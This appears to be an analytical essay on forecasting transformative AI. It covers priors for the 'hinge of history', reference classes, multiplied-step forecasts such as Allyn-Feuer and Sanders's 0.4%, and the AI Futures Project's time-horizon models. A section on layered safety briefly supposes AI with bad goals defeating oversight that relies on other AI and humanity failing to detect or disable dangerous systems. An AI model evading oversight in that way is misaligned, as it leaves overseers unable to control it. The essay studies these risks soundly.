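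To set a prior for the claim that this is the most important century, Karnofsky first assumed that humanity's future will be about as long as its past. Depending on who counts as human, that gives 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and so a prior between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky then argued that this century is unusual even before we consider AI. If there are billions of years ahead, we are among the earliest people who will ever live. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the rest of history, and it can't keep growing at this rate for more than about 80 more centuries. He therefore thought it reasonable to expect a galaxy-spanning civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance that it begins within the next 100. Either way, the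 chance for any one century is about 1 in 1,000.

These signs don't depend on any forecast about AI, but they aren't independent of one another, since population, wealth and technology have grown together. Karnofsky's figure also assumes that such a civilisation is fairly likely to begin. Still, it is close to the range of 0.1% to 1% that MacAskill tentatively reached in his 2019 post, where he accepts that being early in history and living through rapid growth should raise our credence a lot.

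The table shows each prior and its value after updating on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. That is the largest ratio MacAskill would allow for the observation that we seem to live at the hinge of history.

| Prior | Formula | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, counting people | m/n, with a million among 100 trillion | 0.000001% | 0.0001% |
| MacAskill, counting centuries | 1/n, n = 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
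| Ord, Jeffreys' prior, centuries | 1/(2n + 2), n = 2,000 | 0.025% | 2.4% |
| Ord, Laplace's prior, centuries | 1/(n + 2), n = 2,000 | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| Karnofsky | 1/n, n = 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Ord, Jeffreys' prior, lives | about 1/(2n), n = 20 | 2.5% | 72% |
| Ord, Laplace's prior, lives | about 1/n, n = 20 | 5% | 84% |

The claims in the rows differ slightly, but anyone who treats them as rough answers to one question can reach almost any credence from the same evidence. Ord's choice between counting centuries and counting lives matters more than the choice between the Laplace and Jeffreys priors.

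Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%. The lower end comes from multiplying a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, a 50% chance that people would then no longer be the main force in world events, and a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation lasting billions of years. He acknowledged that his estimate was about 100 times higher than his prior of 1 in 1,000, but thought evidence about AI could make up the difference. To do so, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio between about 180 and 430.

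Economic growth involves a similar choice of what to count. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and on that record a sudden jump to 30% or 100% a year looks absurd. Over several thousand years, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and Karnofsky cites a projection from this longer record in which growth explodes between 2043 and 2065. He found the steady growth of the last two centuries a reasonable ground for doubting forecasts of transformative AI by 2036, although he gave it more than a 10% chance himself.

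### Inventions and successor species

Reference classes for the danger from AI differ even more. In the reply to Cowen discussed earlier, Scott Alexander gave two base rates for AI killing everyone. One is about 0%, because none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture killed humanity. The other is about 100%, because a more intelligent human-like species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*, and by Alexander's telling the new species wiped out the old one every time.

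Neither reference class is good. Any surviving civilisation would find that no past invention had killed everyone, however dangerous inventions had been. No early human species designed its successor or had any chance to test it first. Some of the older populations also interbred with the newer ones, so they were not wiped out in the usual sense.

Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 1% for a record of 0 in 100 and about 93% for a record of 12 in 12. The ordinary average of these is 47%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 10%. The choice of averaging method therefore changes the result almost fivefold, even when we agree on the reference classes and weight them equally.

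Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried a more careful version with more classes and more data. One class is the share of species that go extinct when a much more capable species appears, with evidence such as the large animals that vanished soon after people reached their part of the world. Freitas-Groff combined the classes with a weighted geometric mean, giving some less weight by intuition. Because a single class at 0% would make the mean zero, he replaced any 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value. These choices are sensible, and stating them lets a critic change one and see how the estimate changes, but deciding which classes resemble AI still takes judgement.

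### Whether the estimates can justify policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a stronger conclusion from this. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object to governments acting on these particular numbers, but not to giving probabilities to unique events, where they say they largely agree with Alexander. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for human extinction from AI.

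One way to justify a probability is to point to similar past events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition, and that it is harder in some cases than in others. Car insurers might get risk estimates that differ by 20% depending on their data, which is good enough for them. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has noted that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Those classes are at least close to the event. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past extinctions and the industrial revolution give no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

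A forecaster can also use a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can estimate how often large ones occur by extrapolating from the relation between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters estimate how much computation the human brain performs and assume that AI would need about as much, but even if they are right, this gives no information about whether people would lose control of AI.

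That leaves the forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say we wouldn't believe a good election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. They also argue that a record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a number below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

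Those figures assume that the two forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, they differ only on the roughly one in a hundred events whose true probability is below 1%, and much of the luck cancels out. By my calculation, about 100,000 forecasts would then be enough, which is still far more than anyone makes.

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, replied that giving numbers makes people accountable. Narayanan and Kapoor call some risks "negligible", which readers can interpret however they like, whereas a numerical forecast can prove to be poor. The product manager also argued that people who are repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI should lose credibility when they say it is all hype. Numbers also show how opinion changes. In December 2021 the site's forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. This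 rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before Russia invaded, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion.

The Ukraine example is less helpful than it looks, because states have invaded one another many times and the question had a deadline about a year away. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of this kind for AI, including forecasts of its economic effects. Getting those right would be some evidence that a forecaster understands AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute how far that skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

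Numbers also expose inconsistency, even before the outcome is known. The Metaculus reply contains an accidental example. Its hypothetical person puts extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the present estimate, so one in a million is at least ten times too low given this person's other estimates. Nobody could have found that mistake if the person had only called the risk negligible.

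Like Keynes's doubts, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against low estimates too, since nobody has a reference class that supports an estimate of one in a million. They reply that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI. That principle is about who must justify a government policy, not about what to believe. It also doesn't cover their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. A reader commented under the essay that such deep uncertainty should make people doubt this claim as well.

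### What counts as extraordinary

People who reject a 50% credence in transformative AI within ten years often say that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule supports this if an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. Such evidence can otherwise be ordinary. A newspaper report of the winning lottery numbers raises the probability that those numbers won from one in several million to near certainty, because newspapers rarely misprint them, and a misprint could be any other combination.

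On this reading, the saying excludes 50% and allows 1% only for some combinations of prior and evidence. Someone who starts at 1 in 100,000 needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to reach 1% and about 100,000 to reach 50%. To accept 1% and reject 50%, they must believe that the case for transformative AI multiplies the odds by about a thousand but by far less than a hundred thousand. Someone who starts at 5%, like Ord, needs evidence against the claim to get down to 1%.

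The prior depends on how we describe the event. "This is the most influential of a million centuries" sounds extraordinary, while "a well-funded research field achieves its main aim within a century of starting" doesn't. Transformative AI in the next ten years could make both true. The first description favours the sceptic, but using it requires assuming that transformative AI would decide the whole future.

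Someone could drop that assumption instead. Suppose a person gives 50% to transformative AI within ten years but only 1 in 1,000 to living at the hinge of history. These probabilities are consistent if the person gives at most a 0.2% chance that such an AI would be decisive for everything that follows. That is a very confident view, though many people who expect AI to change the economy would say something like it. MacAskill's argument therefore counts against combining a high probability of transformative AI soon with a high probability that it would be decisive, and a person can respond by lowering either one.

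Experts could help judge which claims are extraordinary, but Karnofsky points out in *AI Timelines* that no field of experts studies when transformative AI will arrive. AI researchers know part of the answer, but he compares relying on them alone to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He accepts that the discussion is small and insular, and that this is a good reason to look hard for errors. But anyone who waits for a consensus on every question will never be among the first to notice an important one.

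MacAskill told Ord that one idea seemed extraordinary to him: that almost everything gets decided at one moment, that the moment is now, and that hardly anyone else has noticed. His prior was one way of spelling out why, and if a different prior made the idea seem ordinary, he would suspect a trick. Ord had the opposite reaction. He found it fishy that a prior could make extinction or permanent lock-in next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the evidence. Each man's intuition about what is extraordinary came before his formula, so neither could use his formula to correct the other's intuition.

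## A forecast of 0.4% for transformative AI by 2043

A forecaster can list everything that must happen before an event can occur, estimate the chance of each part, and multiply the estimates, instead of starting from a prior and updating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses this method and gets 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting competitions. Both expected stunning progress in AI over the next twenty years, and the low answer surprised them.

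They entered the paper in a contest held by the foundation behind Davidson's report. The judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

### A demanding definition

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that by 2043 such systems must already be at work throughout the economy, in physical jobs as well as office jobs. They set the limit at $25 an hour, including computing, a share of the cost of training, and a robot body if the job needs one. Under this definition, a human-level AI that wrote well-cited scientific papers would not count if it cost too much to run, and neither would AI that could cheaply do half of all human work.

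The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, whose median answers implied roughly 20% by 2039, used an easier test that left out physical work. Some of the gap between 20% and 0.4% therefore comes from asking different questions.

### The ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that each step happens by 2043, given that the earlier steps do. They also made a rough estimate for 2100.

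| Step | By 2043 | Product so far | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| AGI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% | not needed |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% | 90% |
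| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |

The second step concerns how fast AGI can learn. People take 20 to 30 years to learn skilled work, largely by trying things and seeing what happens. A robot chef that bakes a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving after each, will take as long as a human chef. If AGI appeared in 2035 and had to learn at human speed, it would not be ready for most jobs by 2043. Learning speed hardly matters with a deadline of 2100, so they dropped the step and got 41%.

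Ten numbers below 1 have a small product unless nearly all of them are close to 1. If all ten steps had the same probability, this is how high it would have to be:

| Final forecast | Probability needed for each of ten equal steps |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 58% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 3% | 70% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 93% |

A forecaster who slightly underestimates every step will therefore greatly underestimate the final probability. Adding ten percentage points to each of the ten estimates, up to a limit of 100%, multiplies the final forecast by almost six, to just over 2%. But to reach 50% this way, a forecaster would have to be nearly certain of almost every step.

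Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to try their own numbers and pointed out how hard it is to reach even 10%. Setting every step to 100% except the three for cost, robots, and chips and power gives only 4%. They admitted that the structure makes low answers almost inevitable, and offered their 41% forecast for 2100 as evidence that it can also produce high answers. The 2100 forecast shows that the method isn't biased against AGI as such, but not that the estimates for 2043 are right, since a method that exaggerates obstacles will do so most when many obstacles remain.

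### When one step can replace another

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if every step is necessary. Critics of the forecast objected that several steps are not, because success in one can make up for failure in another. Better algorithms need less computing, and so fewer chips and less electricity. A more capable AI can do useful work with a clumsier robot.

Suppose a project succeeds if five independent scores add up to more than their average total, and each score is equally likely to fall above or below its average. The project has a 50% chance of success. Someone who requires all five scores to be above average will calculate 3%, because they ignore the cases where high scores make up for low ones.

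Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had chosen generic steps that don't assume any particular design for AGI. Their cost step lets cheap hardware make up for inefficient software, and their chip step covers a wide range of possible needs. Readers who think robots are unnecessary can set the robot step to 100%, which raises the forecast to 0.7%. These are fair answers, but they cover only some of the trade-offs. The forecast still treats finding the algorithms as a separate step before the cost calculation, although it is hard to define "the algorithms" for AGI without specifying how much computing they may use.

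### Conditional probabilities

The estimate for each step should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded, which means imagining a world very different from ours. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to do this. They said their estimate for chips and power would have been substantially lower than 46% if they hadn't assumed that AGI was on its way, and they raised their estimate of the risk of war because a country about to lose its markets to another country's AGI might attack.

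Critics thought the forecast had not adjusted its probabilities enough for the success of the other steps. Most of the 30% risk from war comes from the possibility that China invades Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But if chip production has already grown enormously, many of the new factories will probably be elsewhere. Similarly, strict regulation would slow down research and chip-making, so if both have succeeded, there has probably been less regulation.

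The chip step has a clearer problem, because its 46% includes scenarios that the cost step has already excluded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave equal weight to seven possible requirements for silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, ranging from under 100,000 to over a billion. The chance of making enough wafers and power plants is 98% for the smallest requirement and under 1% for the largest. But the chip step assumes that AGI already costs less than $25 an hour. At their own figures of 50 chips to a wafer and $2.50 an hour for each chip, 100 million wafers would cost about $110 trillion a year. That is more than the world's economic output in 2023, and comes to $110 for each of the trillion hours of work they wanted the machines to do. Without the three largest requirements, which the cost step rules out, the chance of making enough chips and power is 79%, and the final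 forecast is 0.7%.

### Delays and accelerations

The forecast implies a 62% chance that at least one of the five possible derailments happens. One objection is that they come too late to matter. If the technical steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, any success probably comes just before the deadline, which leaves little time for a war or pandemic to intervene.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used these steps to estimate the chance that an event along the way would delay an otherwise successful effort until after 2043. With so little time to spare, a delay of a few years would be enough. This answers the objection for pandemics and depressions. It is less convincing for war, since they expected war partly because rivals would see AGI working and feel threatened, and by then little time might remain for a war to cause a delay. Even dropping all five derailments would raise the forecast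 only to 1.1%.

More importantly, the list has separate steps for events that slow AI down but none for events that speed it up. A race between states, an investment boom, or an expensive early AGI that solves the engineering problems that make it expensive could each speed it up. Suppose each has a 5% chance of producing transformative AI by 2043 when it would otherwise not have arrived by then. If they are independent, there is a 14% chance that at least one does so, and the forecast rises from 0.4% to over 14%. With a 1% chance for each, the forecast is still about 3%.

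In the paper, they argued that AI is unlikely to speed up its own development much before it meets their definition. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, but British economic growth per person never exceeded 1% a year in the 1700s. Computers have helped to design better computers for decades without a sudden jump. They also thought that money limits research more than the supply of clever people, since millions of clever people could work on AI and don't. But when a critic showed them the calculation about accelerating events, they agreed that including such events is reasonable and gives much higher numbers. That is a large concession, because doubting their historical argument just enough to give each of three events a 1% chance contributes seven times as much to the forecast as their ten steps do.

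### The "multiple stage fallacy"

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which made about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this way of getting probabilities that are far too low the "multiple stage fallacy".

Part of the problem is that people don't let success at one stage change their view of the next. Suppose Trump is equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at each stage, or a weak one, with a 30% chance at each. His chance at the first stage is 60%. If we use 60% for all six stages, his chance of getting through them all comes out at 5%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is almost certainly a strong one, so his chance at the sixth is about 90%. His true chance of getting through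 all six is 27%. Similarly, someone who learns that researchers have invented algorithms for AGI, taught them to learn faster than people and made them cheap has good reason to think that AI progress is easier than expected and that later steps will go well too.

Other people think it is premature to call this a fallacy. The mathematics is correct if the steps are necessary and the estimates are properly conditional. Good forecasters often break questions into stages, and the label was first based on only two examples, one of which was an estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for future revival, will work. There is a known mechanism that pushes the answers down, but no good measurement of how far, because nobody seems to have compared a large number of such forecasts with forecasts that the same people made in other ways. To refute the 0.4%, a critic therefore has to show which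 estimates are too low, as is possible for the chip step, and not just name the fallacy.

### Inference cost and algorithms

The lowest number on the list is the 16% chance that running an AGI will cost less than $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based this on the computing power of the human brain. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Davidson compared with his own, had put this at about 10^15 operations a second. They raised it to between 10^20 and 10^21, partly because an experiment needed about a thousand artificial neurons to imitate one real neuron, and partly because neurons compute constantly, not only when they fire. At 2023 prices, that much computing would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so the cost has to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

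They expected better chips to supply a factor of 10 to 100. The rest would have to come from AGI needing less computing than a brain. They were so unsure how much it would need that they gave equal credence to ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to a hundred thousand brains or more. Combining the two estimates gives a 16% chance that AGI would cost less than $25 an hour. Because the estimates move in factors of ten, several combinations come out at exactly $25. They left those out, and including them would raise the chance to about 25%.

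The estimate for the brain matters much more. For each factor of ten by which it is too high, the probability of this step rises by ten percentage points. Using Cotra's figure, or even ten times that figure, raises the step to about 66% and the whole forecast to 1.6%.

Critics tested the brain estimate on driving. If driving uses 1% of the brain, the estimate implies that it takes at least 10^18 operations a second, but by a critic's estimate the computers in self-driving cars perform about 10^14. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their range extends by a factor of 10,000 in each direction, so it includes 10^14, and that the cars still handled unfamiliar situations much worse than people do. But 10^14 is at the very bottom of the range, which is a reason to move the range down.

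Events since 2023 count against some of these assumptions more than others. The 60% for algorithms rested largely on four tasks that AI had not mastered by 2023: walking, driving, reading medical scans, and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. In July 2026 an AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, which makes 60% look too low. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AI to do best at tasks like mathematics, where a computer can check answers quickly and cheaply, as it can in chess and Go. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the second step, which concerns jobs where feedback comes slowly from the physical world.

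The price of AI output of a given quality has also fallen steeply since 2023, which supports the idea that software can provide much of the saving. But the price of a page of text doesn't show what an hour of AI work would cost, because an agent that does a job alone all day will use far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated in 2023 that an AI agent that consulted GPT-4 a thousand times a second could cost over $100,000 an hour.

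Someone persuaded by all of this could put both software steps at 100% and the cost step at 66%. The forecast would then be about 7%, so even large changes to the three most disputed estimates leave it well below 50%.

### Multiplying the failures of safety

The same method can make disaster look unlikely. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne described four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or we might be able to detect and disable dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

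Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, showed how much this depends on how we describe the layers. The best way to oversee powerful AI is probably to use other AI, which works only if that AI has the right goals. Grossi therefore divided oversight into methods that rely on well-behaved AI and methods that don't, and split the original 50% chance of success evenly between them. If the AI's goals are bad, the methods that rely on it fail, so the chance that oversight works falls to 25% and the chance of disaster rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. Counting a ban on research as another method of oversight, which would also have failed by this point, raises the chance of disaster to 10.4%.

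So adding detail can raise a forecast by half as well as lower it. A defender of the original model can answer that its 50% for oversight already assumed the AI had bad goals, so there is nothing left to subtract. Grossi's numbers come from giving each part equal probability, which has the usual problem that the answer depends on how we choose the parts.

Grossi then went in the opposite direction, supposing a fifth layer for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, since nobody knows whether the list of four is complete. If this layer has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster halves to about 3.1%. If it turns out to contain four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster drops to 0.39%. Supposing eight layers instead of four is therefore enough to produce almost exactly Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for transformative AI. Grossi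 concluded that we can't sensibly give the unknown layer a probability, or even a range, and so probably can't give one to disaster either.

The layers can also affect one another. After nuclear accidents, governments and investors turned away from reactors, which on one view delayed safer designs. Grossi suggested that a failed attempt to ban AI research might similarly leave us with outdated oversight methods when powerful AI arrived anyway. Multiplying four numbers leaves out this effect unless someone lowers the later ones to account for it.

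We could also count routes to transformative AI by 2043 instead of the requirements that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 7% chance, the chance that at least one works is 52%. Each route sounds unlikely, whereas each of their ten steps sounds fairly likely, yet their forecast is only 0.4%. Whether we list routes or requirements can therefore greatly affect the forecast, even before we estimate any probabilities.

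### A floor of 1%

Some people who worry about AI defend a minimum probability instead of a best estimate. They argue that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, so anyone reasonably uncertain must give it at least a 1% chance within ten years, or even five. They think a 1% risk is enough to justify precautions.

Sceptics reply that any single decade has far less than a 1% chance unless there is evidence that it is special. They think language models lack something essential, such as the ability to notice what they can't do and learn it efficiently, so improving these models is not progress toward superintelligence. Early success can also mislead. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of Charles Babbage's planned computer, and the first general-purpose electronic computer did not appear until 1945.

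The defenders can accept the story about Lovelace. In 1843 it would have been reasonable to think rapid progress 99% likely to stall, which still leaves a 1% chance that it wouldn't. They also point out that sceptics may be wrong about language models. Someone who is 95% sure that present methods lead nowhere, but would give superintelligence a 20% chance within ten years if those methods are on the right track, must give it at least 1% overall. To go much lower, the sceptic has to be more than 95% sure about something well-informed people disagree on, or give superintelligence less than a 20% chance even if present methods are on the right track.

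This is a good argument against very low numbers, but it doesn't establish a floor of exactly 1%. Spreading a 25% chance of AGI within a century evenly over ten decades gives 2.5% each, and dividing that by five for the coming decade, because the sceptics may be right, gives 0.5%. Nor can 1% be a minimum for every claim, because the probabilities of a thousand mutually exclusive predictions would then add up to far more than 100%. The floor also concerns superintelligence, so it doesn't directly contradict a forecast of 0.4% for cheap AI that does nearly all human work.

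Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that 0.4% is less extreme than it looks. They listed 20 ways for transformative AI to fail to arrive by 2043 and two ways for it to arrive, which suggests a neutral starting point of 9% instead of 50%. They admitted that a list with the proportions reversed would give 91%. They also argued that independent forecasts that agree should make us more confident than any one of them does, so ten essays that all say 20% should leave us below 20%.

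This last argument works only if the neutral point is above 20%. If the starting point is 50%, a well-informed forecast of 20% is evidence against the event, and two independent ones lower the probability to about 6%. But if the starting point is their own 9%, the same forecast is evidence for the event, and two of them raise the probability to 38%.

A floor of 1% is easier to defend than a ceiling of, say, 10%, because a little doubt about one's own reasoning is enough to raise a very low forecast. Someone who gives 90% of their credence to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation and 10% to a view on which the chance is 30% should forecast 3.4%. The same doubt lowers very high forecasts, so it equally supports a ceiling of about 99%, but it has almost no effect on a forecast of 50%. To keep the forecast under 10%, we would have to examine each view on which transformative AI is likely and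 show that it deserves little weight.

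## Forecasts of 50% within a few years

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has probably made the best-known case for a high probability. One of its members, Kokotajlo, gave more than 50% to an intelligence explosion that Erdil put at 20%. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which, during 2027, AI takes over programming at a leading company and becomes far more capable than any person.

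The year in the title *AI 2027* was the one its authors thought most likely, though many readers took it as their central estimate. Their medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance, were later. Someone who gives 15% to 2027 and 12% to each of the next three years has 2027 as the most likely year but a median at the end of 2030. In January 2026 several newspapers compared the authors' old most likely year with their new medians and announced a long delay. The AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct this mistake.

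### What the 50% is a probability of

The group forecasts several milestones, and the gap between them matters as much as the dates.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
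| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The last of these is the group's version of AGI. An Automated Coder is much narrower, since it might be unable to run a law firm or plan a clinical trial. Transformative AI requires more than either, because the economy has to change, which depends on how fast businesses adopt AI and on physical work that an Automated Coder doesn't do. Someone can therefore consistently give an Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by some date and give transformative AI a much lower chance of arriving by the same date.

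The forecasters disagree about how long it will take to get from the Automated Coder to AGI. In January 2026, Kokotajlo expected about one year, while his colleague Eli Lifland expected about three.

Since August 2026 the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by contrast, gave a 62% chance to at least one derailment, such as a war or regulation, by 2043. Applying their figure to a forecast of 50% would cut it to 19%. That cut is too large for a forecast covering a few years, but it shows that the two camps are partly answering different questions.

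### From task length to a date

The group's model began with measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, though the agent itself may need only minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter, because the agent has to succeed four times out of five.

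METR's original data, from March 2025, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. Turning that trend into a date takes three numbers: the current horizon, the doubling time, and the horizon at which coding would count as automated. If the doubling time stays constant,

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

If the current 80% horizon is one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching a horizon of one year takes about 11 doublings, and three years takes about 12.5.

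| Doubling time | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a three-year horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 77 | 88 | 11 |
| 5.5 months | 60 | 69 | 9 |
| 4 months | 44 | 50 | 6 |

Cutting the threshold from three years to one reduces the number of doublings needed by log₂(3), or about 1.6, whatever the current horizon is. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by a little over six months.

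Kokotajlo made this change in April 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut his threshold from three years to one because Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because METR had revised its measurements and newer models had kept up the fast pace. His median for the Automated Coder moved about 18 months earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the simple calculation, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months and the lower threshold by another 6. The full model gives a smaller change because it doesn't keep the doubling time constant.

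METR can measure the doubling time, but the threshold is a guess about when a company would prefer AI to its engineers. Kokotajlo changed that guess by a factor of three after seeing one impressive product. The change may have been a good judgement, but nobody can check it against the horizon data.

The measurements are uncertain too. When METR (2026) introduced the revised version of its test, it reported that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

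The time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks when the work can be checked easily and with few resources, and a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. At four months per doubling, the gap between the longest and shortest of these horizons is about two years of progress.

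### A curve that speeds up

The April 2025 models allowed for steady doubling, but they also gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The argument for such a curve is that an AI able to do everything a person can do would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some point, and steady doubling would never make it infinite.

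The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. An AI with a one-hour horizon then reaches one year in 27 months, instead of the 44 it would need if every doubling took four months, and it passes every finite length within 40 months. An AI that starts with a one-minute horizon, sixty times shorter, reaches one year in 33 months, only six months later. The choice of threshold also matters little, since going from one year to three takes less than two months.

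In 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal argued that the authors had given too little justification for this curve. The authors defended the idea of faster doublings but dropped one argument for it, which relied on the difference between the AI systems companies release and those they keep internal. They agreed that a graph they had publicised was not typical of their model's output, and that their forecast for one benchmark didn't fit their own horizon trend. They paid titotal $500 for finding errors. Titotal also objected more generally to putting numbers on such a speculative scenario.

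A fuller reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, says that some of the criticisms were useful in building the model's successor. That successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April models had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and little came from events since April.

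Lifland had partly allowed for this. The April models produced medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, but Lifland chose a median of 2030 because the models might be missing something. In August 2026 Lifland still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

### The record of revisions

The group has published its members' past medians for AGI, and their reasons for changing them where they remember.

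| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's earlier revisions were larger. His answers on a forecasting site in 2018 implied a median of about 2070, and by November 2020 his median was 2030. During 2025 both forecasters moved their estimates later, as did a third contributor to the April models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company with more conservative estimates, describes them as gradually moving toward its position and then abruptly moving back in early 2026.

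By August 2026 the group was dissatisfied with time horizons because it was unclear which horizon, if any, an Automated Coder would have. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working at 2 times normal speed and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times. He expected the gain, meaning the multiple minus 1, to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

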